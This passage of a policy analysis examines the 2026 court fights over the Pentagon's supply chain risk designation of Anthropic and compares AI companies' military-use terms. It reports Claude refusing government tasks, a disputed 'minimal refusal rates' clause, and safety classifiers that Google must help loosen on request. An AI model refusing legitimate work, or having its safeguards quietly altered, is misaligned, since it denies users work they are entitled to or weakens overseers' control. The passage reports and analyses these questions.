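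Lin held that the statute, section 3252, concerns covert acts and hacking, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it and that the Pentagon tests each new model before deploying it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having questioned the Pentagon and publicly defended its terms.

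She also found procedural faults. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael had provided it instead. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but he discussed none in his letters.

The government's best argument on this point was that dropping Anthropic as a direct supplier would not remove Claude from products that subcontractors deliver. Lin answered that Michael did not give this reason in his memo, and that ordinary purchasing rules appear to cover risky subcontractors. Her answer is only partly convincing, because the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor could argue that Claude is one.

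Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Hegseth's post had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo said that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. But it had also said that it feared a poisoned model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded that the refusal alone could not explain the government's actions, because accepting the terms would not have protected Anthropic.

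**Due process.** Under the Fifth Amendment, the government generally has to give a company notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right, unless the matter is urgent. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin relied partly on a ruling that the Washington appeals court had issued nine days earlier. That court held that Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", should have had a chance to reply before the listing became final.

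Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order, and decided that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. She left the injunction's terms to a separate order. The government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid all commercial dealings. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Her decision doesn't require any agency to buy Claude or prevent one from lawfully ending a contract. She also ruled in favour of the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the Executive Office of the President and the National Endowment for the Arts, because Anthropic had no evidence that they had carried out the measures. She had herself used the National Endowment for the Arts as an example in March.

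Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon in court, criticised the ruling the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agrees that judges may review national security decisions, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin allowed, but it doesn't justify banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

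### The Washington rulings

On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered whether the designation was lawful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and sped up the case for that reason.

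At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the administration's rhetoric and the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off. He said the Pentagon would still have to worry about the model being unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, added that Anthropic might impose new limits later. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude if it distrusted the model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice.

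The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the judges distinguished section 4713 from the narrower section 3252. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Anthropic would enforce its contract terms through training, and that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage" as a result. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority cited both Claude's refusals of government requests and a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

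**Free speech.** The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's advocacy on AI policy.

The majority considered due process satisfied because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest the decision afterwards.

Henderson dissented. She argued that the government had read the statute too broadly, because Congress wanted to protect federal systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department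 of War* describes her as arguing that Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk, which is the opposite of her position.

The split did not follow party lines. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

### Does training a model to refuse count as manipulation?

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

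The wording supports the majority. "Any person" covers suppliers who aren't hostile, and "maliciously" applies to only one of the listed acts. Motive also doesn't change the practical consequences. If a missile-defence system fails because its software refuses a request, the soldiers it was protecting are in the same danger whatever the developer intended.

On the other side, "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers commonly read a general term in that position as covering only acts of the same kind as those before it. The majority's definition also has hardly any limit, because every developer arranges what its model does. Under that definition, a company "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse to write computer viruses, or even to answer politely.

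If the definition covers almost every supplier, their remaining protection is the two findings the secretary has to make, on necessity and on less intrusive measures, and judges usually defer to the government on such questions. Henderson's warning therefore fairly describes the consequences of the majority's reading, even if the majority is right that the statute doesn't always require a bad motive.

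A narrower reading of "manipulate" could avoid both problems. The word might cover only changes to a product that the buyer doesn't know about or hasn't accepted. An engineer who secretly adds a refusal for idealistic reasons would then be a supply chain risk, but a company that writes the same limit into a contract would not.

The courts also described the facts differently. Lin found that the usage restrictions in the Pentagon's version of Claude were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority thought Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce them through training. Both statements can be true, since a company that has no access to a deployed model could still train the next version to refuse more requests.

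The evidence that this had already happened is weak. The refusals in Lin's record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, which used the ordinary commercial Claude. If the majority meant the same incident, it reveals little about the version Anthropic built for national security users. By Michael's account, the dispute over an overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking with a software supplier, questioned Claude's use in the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

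### Why the courts disagreed about speech and due process

Judge Lin considered the public announcements and a designation, while the Washington court reviewed only the action under section 4713. Retaliation is easiest to see in Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, because a disagreement over military uses of Claude doesn't explain why a contractor should stop using Claude in a chatbot.

The order of events gives the majority some support on the narrower exclusion, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused. But Amodei had already published an essay on autonomous weapons and surveillance in January and discussed both subjects in an interview on 12 February. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among its reasons. The Pentagon would probably have dropped a supplier that quietly refused its terms, but it is much less certain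 that it would have declared that supplier a national security risk.

On due process, the government's claim of urgency looks weak. Swingle said the Pentagon had to act quickly, yet it gave itself six months to stop using Claude. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon may have had good reason to remove Claude gradually, but doing so would also have left Anthropic a few days to reply.

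According to Anthropic's petition, the majority considered the procedural faults harmless because a reply "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Lin took the opposite view of the section 3252 faults, reasoning that Hegseth might have changed his mind if Anthropic had explained that it couldn't interfere with a deployed model.

Neither court has to follow the other. In early September, Anthropic argued that its victory in California should carry weight with the appeals court in Washington, and the government urged that court to reject the argument (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight*).

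### Pending requests and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or all the active judges of the Washington court, to hear the case again. Its petition makes four arguments:

- The majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor.
- Hegseth bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a response.
- The ruling conflicts with the court's own earlier decisions on due process.
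- The majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

Anthropic also warns in its petition that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Earlier in the case, supporters including 149 former judges, former civilian heads of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed many briefs for Anthropic.

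The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, Foretek reports. It can point out that the Pentagon has rarely used section 4713, but a ruling that makes the section easier to use could make its use more common, which is a reason for the full court to review the case now.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when his article appeared on 20 November. If it agrees, it will ordinarily cancel the September judgment, but that alone wouldn't lift the designation, which was in force before the judgment.

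In the San Francisco case, the government appealed the March injunction on 2 April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. In August, Lin's final decision replaced that temporary injunction with a permanent one. The government would need to appeal the final decision to overturn it, and it is unclear whether it has. Lin refused to delay the permanent injunction by even seven days, noting that the government had followed the temporary one for five months without showing any harm.

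### What the rulings allow in practice

| | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Exclude Claude from its systems and contracts under section 4713; choose another supplier | Rely on the section 3252 designation; forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic at all |
| Defence contractors | Use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon | Use Claude in their work on Pentagon contracts |
| Most civilian agencies | Use Claude, or choose another supplier for ordinary reasons | Drop Claude to carry out Trump's order |

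An engineering firm could use Claude to write software for a hospital, for example, but could not use it on code for the Pentagon. A shared tool, such as an accounting system that handles both customers, is harder to classify, and the firm would be safer asking the Pentagon before using Claude in it.

The Pentagon can also lift its own designation, because the September judgment permits the exclusion but doesn't require it. Officials have already treated some Anthropic products differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

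### What neither court decided

The courts had to decide what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier, and Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. They did not have to decide whether Anthropic's restrictions were wise, and neither court ruled on whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are lawful, or whether Claude is reliable enough for either.

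Even a complete victory for either side would therefore not oblige the Pentagon to sign a contract with those restrictions or Anthropic to drop them. Neither case tested whether Hegseth could have carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act against the company.

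## What military uses do other AI companies allow?

OpenAI and Google state much the same limits as Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans, and no autonomous weapons without human control. Unlike Anthropic, both have reportedly accepted contracts that let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. The contract wording around that phrase determines what their limits rule out. OpenAI has published some of its wording, Google's is known only from a press report, and most of the Pentagon's other AI suppliers have disclosed nothing.

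### Policies that companies changed on their own

About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven before the company withdrew from it in 2018, according to NeuronFeed. That June, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

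OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The new version still forbade using its services to harm people or develop weapons, but it no longer banned other military work, such as cybersecurity. TechRadar reports that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon was using the company's models through Microsoft while the ban was still in place. Microsoft had a licence to sell the models on its Azure cloud service, where OpenAI's policy didn't apply.

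A company can change policies like these at any time, and customers who buy through a reseller may never have agreed to them. Limits in a contract are harder to remove because both parties have to agree to the change.

### Starlink's limits in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, restricted a military customer during a war well before Anthropic's dispute. In September 2022 Ukraine asked the company to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk refused, and later said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink, which it had supplied for communications, to control drones.

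The restriction didn't last in that form. By 2026, Ukrainian manufacturers were fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones. The Pentagon had begun paying for some of Ukraine's service in June 2023 under its own contract, which gave the US government more say over the terms.

Starlink is a better example of what the Pentagon fears than Claude is. SpaceX ran the network and could decide where it worked, so its refusal to provide coverage in Crimea took effect at once. Ukraine had no comparable replacement. Anthropic could not access a model the Pentagon had already deployed. Musk's defenders can reply that a private company shouldn't have to join an attack it believes could start a wider war, and that Ukraine had no contractual right to the coverage.

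### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from a unit of the Israeli military. A month earlier The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, kept recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft's standard terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

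Microsoft reviewed its own business records and said it did not read the customer's data. The records supported parts of the report, including its claims that the unit used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions but kept its other contracts with Israel, including those for cybersecurity.

The case shows that a supplier can enforce a usage restriction against a government in wartime. But enforcement depended on outsiders, because Microsoft acted only after journalists described what was on its servers. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, so the withdrawal may have affected where Israel stored the calls more than its use of them.

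Israel could argue, as the Pentagon did, that an army can't plan around a supplier that may withdraw in the middle of a war. But Microsoft enforced a term that already applied to Israel, while the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop terms the Pentagon had accepted.

### The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract

When OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the company's principles, including "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

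OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" against using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract passages it quotes are narrower than these red lines.

The main passage begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Anthropic refused essentially the same term. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi considers such explicit wording unusual in defence contracts.

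The next sentence limits the use of weapons. The Pentagon will not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" if the law, a regulation or "Department policy" calls for human control. Two parts of that sentence determine how much it forbids. "Independently" excludes a model that recommends targets to an officer, and the final condition makes the limit depend on rules outside the contract. Applied to three possible uses, the clause works out as follows:

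- A model ranks targets and an officer approves each one. The clause allows this, even if the officer spends 20 seconds on the decision.
- A model takes over a weapon that Pentagon policy requires a person to control. The clause forbids this.
- A model directs a weapon that has passed both senior reviews for autonomous weapons. The clause doesn't clearly forbid this, because Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lets approved weapons select their own targets.

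Likewise, the model may not take over other high-stakes decisions if the rules require a person's approval. Another sentence requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which the directive already required.

According to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the main difference between the companies is that Anthropic wanted to ban its two excluded uses even if the government considered them legal, while OpenAI's published clause forbids little that the law or the Pentagon's own rules don't already forbid.

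### If the Pentagon changes its policy

Suppose a revised directive no longer required any human control over drones that attack vehicles in a marked area. If "Department policy" means whatever policy is in force at the time, the Pentagon could then use OpenAI's model to direct those drones without breaking the clause or renegotiating the contract.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". On this reading, the Pentagon would still have to follow the old standard when it used OpenAI's models.

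The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. The sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. An unpublished part of the contract might settle the matter, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue from the published text that the parties would have dated this policy too if they had meant a particular version.

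Even if OpenAI is right, continuing to apply the 2023 directive is a modest safeguard. It would protect against a weaker later directive, but the 2023 directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

### Cloud-only deployment and OpenAI's classifiers

OpenAI argues that the way it supplies the model is a stronger protection than the contract's wording, which it says critics focus on too much. The model runs only on cloud servers, not on "edge devices", meaning computers inside drones or other equipment. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so the model supplied under this agreement can't be used to run one.

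Cloud deployment largely prevents a model from guiding a small attack drone in a jammed area, because a drone that loses its link can't send a picture to a distant server and wait for instructions. But a weapon doesn't have to carry the software that selects its target. A model on a server could choose targets for aircraft that keep a satellite link, or assign them to a group of drones before launch. Targeting systems such as Maven also run at headquarters. Preventing other designs of autonomous weapons therefore depends on the contract and the classifiers.

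Classifiers are smaller programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and can block a response. OpenAI runs and updates them itself, and says they let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It also promises that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop". OpenAI says these measures make its agreement safer than Anthropic's original contract. The comparison has some merit, since Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits in the Pentagon's version of Claude.

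A rule is harder to enforce with classifiers when it forbids a use only in some circumstances. A classifier could recognise a request to choose a target, but the text of the request might not show whether an officer will review the answer or whether policy requires that review. In its national security principles, published in July, OpenAI acknowledges that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

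OpenAI said in February that it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the contract. In a May letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described a milder first step, saying it will "work with the Department to remediate" any forbidden use it finds. It also wrote that it "will incorporate" technical guardrails, so it is unclear how many were operating by then.

Biddle found that the Pentagon, in its 2025 prototype contracts, asked all four developers to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments instead.

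### The surveillance amendment

The first version of OpenAI's contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". That wording didn't clearly cover location records and other data that the government can buy from brokers, the gap Amodei had warned about. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to change the contract after a widespread backlash, but had not signed the new wording by 3 March.

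Under the amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The parties added that this prohibits deliberate tracking, including tracking that uses purchased personal data. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls the inclusion of purchased data one of the most important changes. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

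This concession is substantial because an analyst could not use the model to build profiles of chosen Americans from purchased data, even if the purchase was legal. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave the same uncertainty about counterintelligence searches as Anthropic's limit did.

The Pentagon had refused to write Anthropic's surveillance limit into a contract, but within days it accepted a limit on the same subject in OpenAI's amendment. Officials may have seen a difference, because OpenAI's clause begins "consistent with applicable laws" and its contract elsewhere accepts all lawful purposes. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether the Pentagon had offered any company terms that it did not offer Anthropic (Warren, 2026).

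The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released only fragments of the contract, so outsiders had to trust Altman's account of the rest. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the agreement "80% safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, but his criticism has some basis, because OpenAI's weapons clause is conditional even though its red lines are not.

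### What OpenAI now means by human judgment

In July 2026 OpenAI published its principles for national security partnerships. The company doesn't rule out supporting offensive military operations or work on targeting, although systems that automate much of the targeting process need closer review.

The principles forbid systems that identify, select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by people. Appropriate judgment requires people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use, but it "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action".

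A drone sent to attack any military truck on a given road could meet this standard, although it is an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition. The July principles are therefore hard to reconcile with a simple promise not to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the principles apply to its existing Pentagon work and are consistent with the earlier restrictions. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described OpenAI as barring the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

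The two positions are consistent only if the February promise means "without appropriate human judgment", which is close to the Pentagon's own standard. OpenAI goes beyond the directive in one respect. It warns that reviewers may defer to a machine or lack time to assess its output, and says it will consider whether people can exercise real judgment, not merely whether someone is formally in the loop. If applied strictly, that test would exclude a 20-second approval.

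OpenAI intends to build precedents as it applies the principles to individual projects, and will share them inside the company. It says democratic institutions should decide the hardest questions, and it supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The disputed "minimal refusal rates" clause

A document released in September 2026 suggested that OpenAI had promised the Pentagon a model that rarely refuses requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract version numbered P00003 that asks for "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, records that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

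OpenAI denies that it accepted the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon. By his account, OpenAI rejected the wording, the Pentagon removed it, and the signed contract doesn't contain it.

The Pentagon also denies that the clause was in the final agreement. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, suggested there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the signed contract.

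Other evidence suggests that the document is the signed version. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

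Both sides agree that the Pentagon asked for the clause, but it is unresolved whether OpenAI accepted it. Only the complete signed version of P00003 would settle the question.

An intelligence officer has good reason to want a model that answers questions about missile crews, and Claude's refusals of government tasks later counted against Anthropic in court. But a target for refusals doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from correct ones. Declining an illegal request would move a model further from the target, unless other terms made an exception.

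### Google's and xAI's terms

Google reached an agreement for classified work in late April 2026, according to a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify. The contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. Under its terms, the system is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, and should not be used for either "without appropriate human oversight and control".

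Google's weapons clause is broader than OpenAI's in that it expressly includes target selection, but its "should not" is weaker than the "will not" in OpenAI's contract. Someone must also decide what oversight is appropriate, and Google apparently can't, since the agreement gives it no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Critics cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) argue that the limits are not legally binding. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the consensus against both uses without appropriate human oversight.

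Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, while OpenAI says it keeps full control over its own. If both accounts are accurate, this difference matters more than the one in wording, because the government can require Google, but not OpenAI, to help loosen its technical safeguards.

Google has set another kind of limit by withdrawing from a particular project. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can avoid building a weapon this way, but it can't control how the military uses a general-purpose model it has already supplied.

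xAI, Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, agreed in February to supply its Grok model for classified systems, and Reuters counts it among the companies with such deals. The terms of its agreement have not become public, and Warren asked Hegseth how they differed from those of the later agreements.

### The May agreements and GenAI.mil

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The seven were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to Military Times reporter Noury. Oracle soon became the eighth. Their products range from chips and cloud computing to models. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released a model to the public.

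The reported wording of Google's contract casts doubt on the assumption in The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. The Pentagon has not published any of the agreements, and Warren asked for the full text of all eight by 20 July and an explanation of any differences. When Biddle wrote in September, the government had released a contract for OpenAI's classified work but none for the other companies.

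The eight agreements give any company that wants an exception less bargaining power, because the Pentagon no longer depends on Claude alone and can turn to another supplier. The New York Times, which Warren cites, reported that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its limits.

Most military staff encounter these models in ordinary office work. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, a platform approved for sensitive but unclassified information that had offered Google's Gemini since December 2025. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that staff can use the new version of ChatGPT to prepare planning, policy and logistics documents and to do repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. The disputed limits on weapons hardly matter for this work, though a personnel office could still use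 the platform to process data about Americans.

### What the June memorandum demands of suppliers

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 mainly addresses a supplier's power over a system it has already delivered. The memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "all lawful uses".

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that soldiers depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A developer could comply and still forbid a use in its written terms, as long as it had no way to stop the military from ignoring the ban.

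This may conflict with OpenAI's arrangement, under which OpenAI runs the servers' safety software, updates its classifiers and can block requests. If the Pentagon approved these controls in the contract, the controls may comply with the memorandum. But an update that started blocking a type of military request might need separate approval, and OpenAI would then no longer have the "full discretion" it claims. Terminating the contract could cause a similar conflict if units relied on the model.

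The memorandum also requires agencies, to the extent the law allows, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. An agency can make an exception of up to a year for national security reasons, but must report it to the president's advisers within 30 days.

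A single refusal would hardly be a repeated pattern, and a company that openly negotiates a limit before signing has not disabled anything. But the memorandum doesn't define a repeated pattern, so suppliers can't be sure what counts as one. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the policies into contract requirements and advises AI companies to watch for them.

Another provision gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers. This addresses the Pentagon's dependence on one company, which is its best argument against Anthropic, without restricting what any company may refuse.

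The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but it gives no one the right to enforce this in court. The privacy organisation EPIC dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the government accepts that there is a line against unlawful surveillance, but the memorandum doesn't settle whether developers, the executive, courts or Congress should draw it.

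In October the Pentagon added contract rules on political neutrality in AI, described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. If the Pentagon reports an AI answer that appears to break these rules, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. Officials may also ask for the supplier's acceptable use policy and details of its safeguards, so buyers could learn more about a developer's limits before they sign.

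### Employee protest

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven remains the clearest success for employees protesting military work. The petition drew 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees reportedly resigned. Their protest disrupted the Pentagon's work less than it might seem, because Palantir took over as the main contractor.

Microsoft employees campaigned for months against the company's work for Israel. In August 2025, Microsoft dismissed four of them after protests at its headquarters, and the following month it disabled Unit 8200's services. The press reports came out after the campaign began but before Microsoft decided to disable the services, so it is hard to tell how much the employees influenced that decision.

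In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the Pentagon agreement and said that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. Both companies still agreed to do classified work, though OpenAI's surveillance amendment came after a backlash from employees and others. OpenAI also says it held listening sessions with staff before publishing its July principles.

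Employees had more leverage in 2018, when Google had a small military business and could leave one project. By 2026 the Pentagon could choose among several suppliers, and a company that withdrew would have left the work to its competitors.

### The companies compared

| Company | Stated limits | Contract wording | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans; no fully autonomous weapons | Refused all lawful uses | Contract terms; no access to deployed models |
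| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | Partly published: all lawful purposes, with a conditional weapons clause and a surveillance limit | Cloud-only deployment, its own classifiers, cleared staff, termination |
| Google | No domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Reported, not verified: any lawful government purpose; "should not be used" for either | No veto; must help adjust filters on request |
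| xAI (SpaceX) | None known for its Pentagon work | Not public; announced as lawful operational use | Not known |
| Microsoft | Standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians | Pentagon terms not public; announced as lawful operational use | Disabled services for an Israeli unit in 2025 |
| Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | Not known for these agreements | Not public; announced as lawful operational use | Not known |

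OpenAI has the strongest technical controls of those described publicly, and Anthropic insisted on the firmest contractual limits. No one has shown that either approach stops a forbidden use inside a classified network, where outsiders can't observe the result.

### Disputes in Ukraine, China and Europe

Ukraine has had similar disputes, but more with suppliers of communications and drones, such as Starlink and DJI, than with developers of frontier models. DJI, a Chinese drone manufacturer, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 to keep its products out of combat. Soldiers on both sides kept flying DJI drones obtained from other sellers. A company that sells hardware through shops has far less control over how its products are used than one that runs a satellite network.

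The best-known Chinese case involves Llama, an American model that Meta lets anyone download. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted it for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company couldn't withdraw copies that people had already downloaded. Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies the same month. If a Chinese developer refused a request from its own army, censorship might keep the dispute from becoming public, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that none had refused.

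In the published record, European governments appear mostly as OpenAI's partners in cyber defence. These partners include France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's July principles apply to this work too, but finding software vulnerabilities seldom raises the question of who selects a target. A European army's use of an American model in a targeting system would be a harder case, because the developer's limits, American policy and the buyer's law could all conflict.
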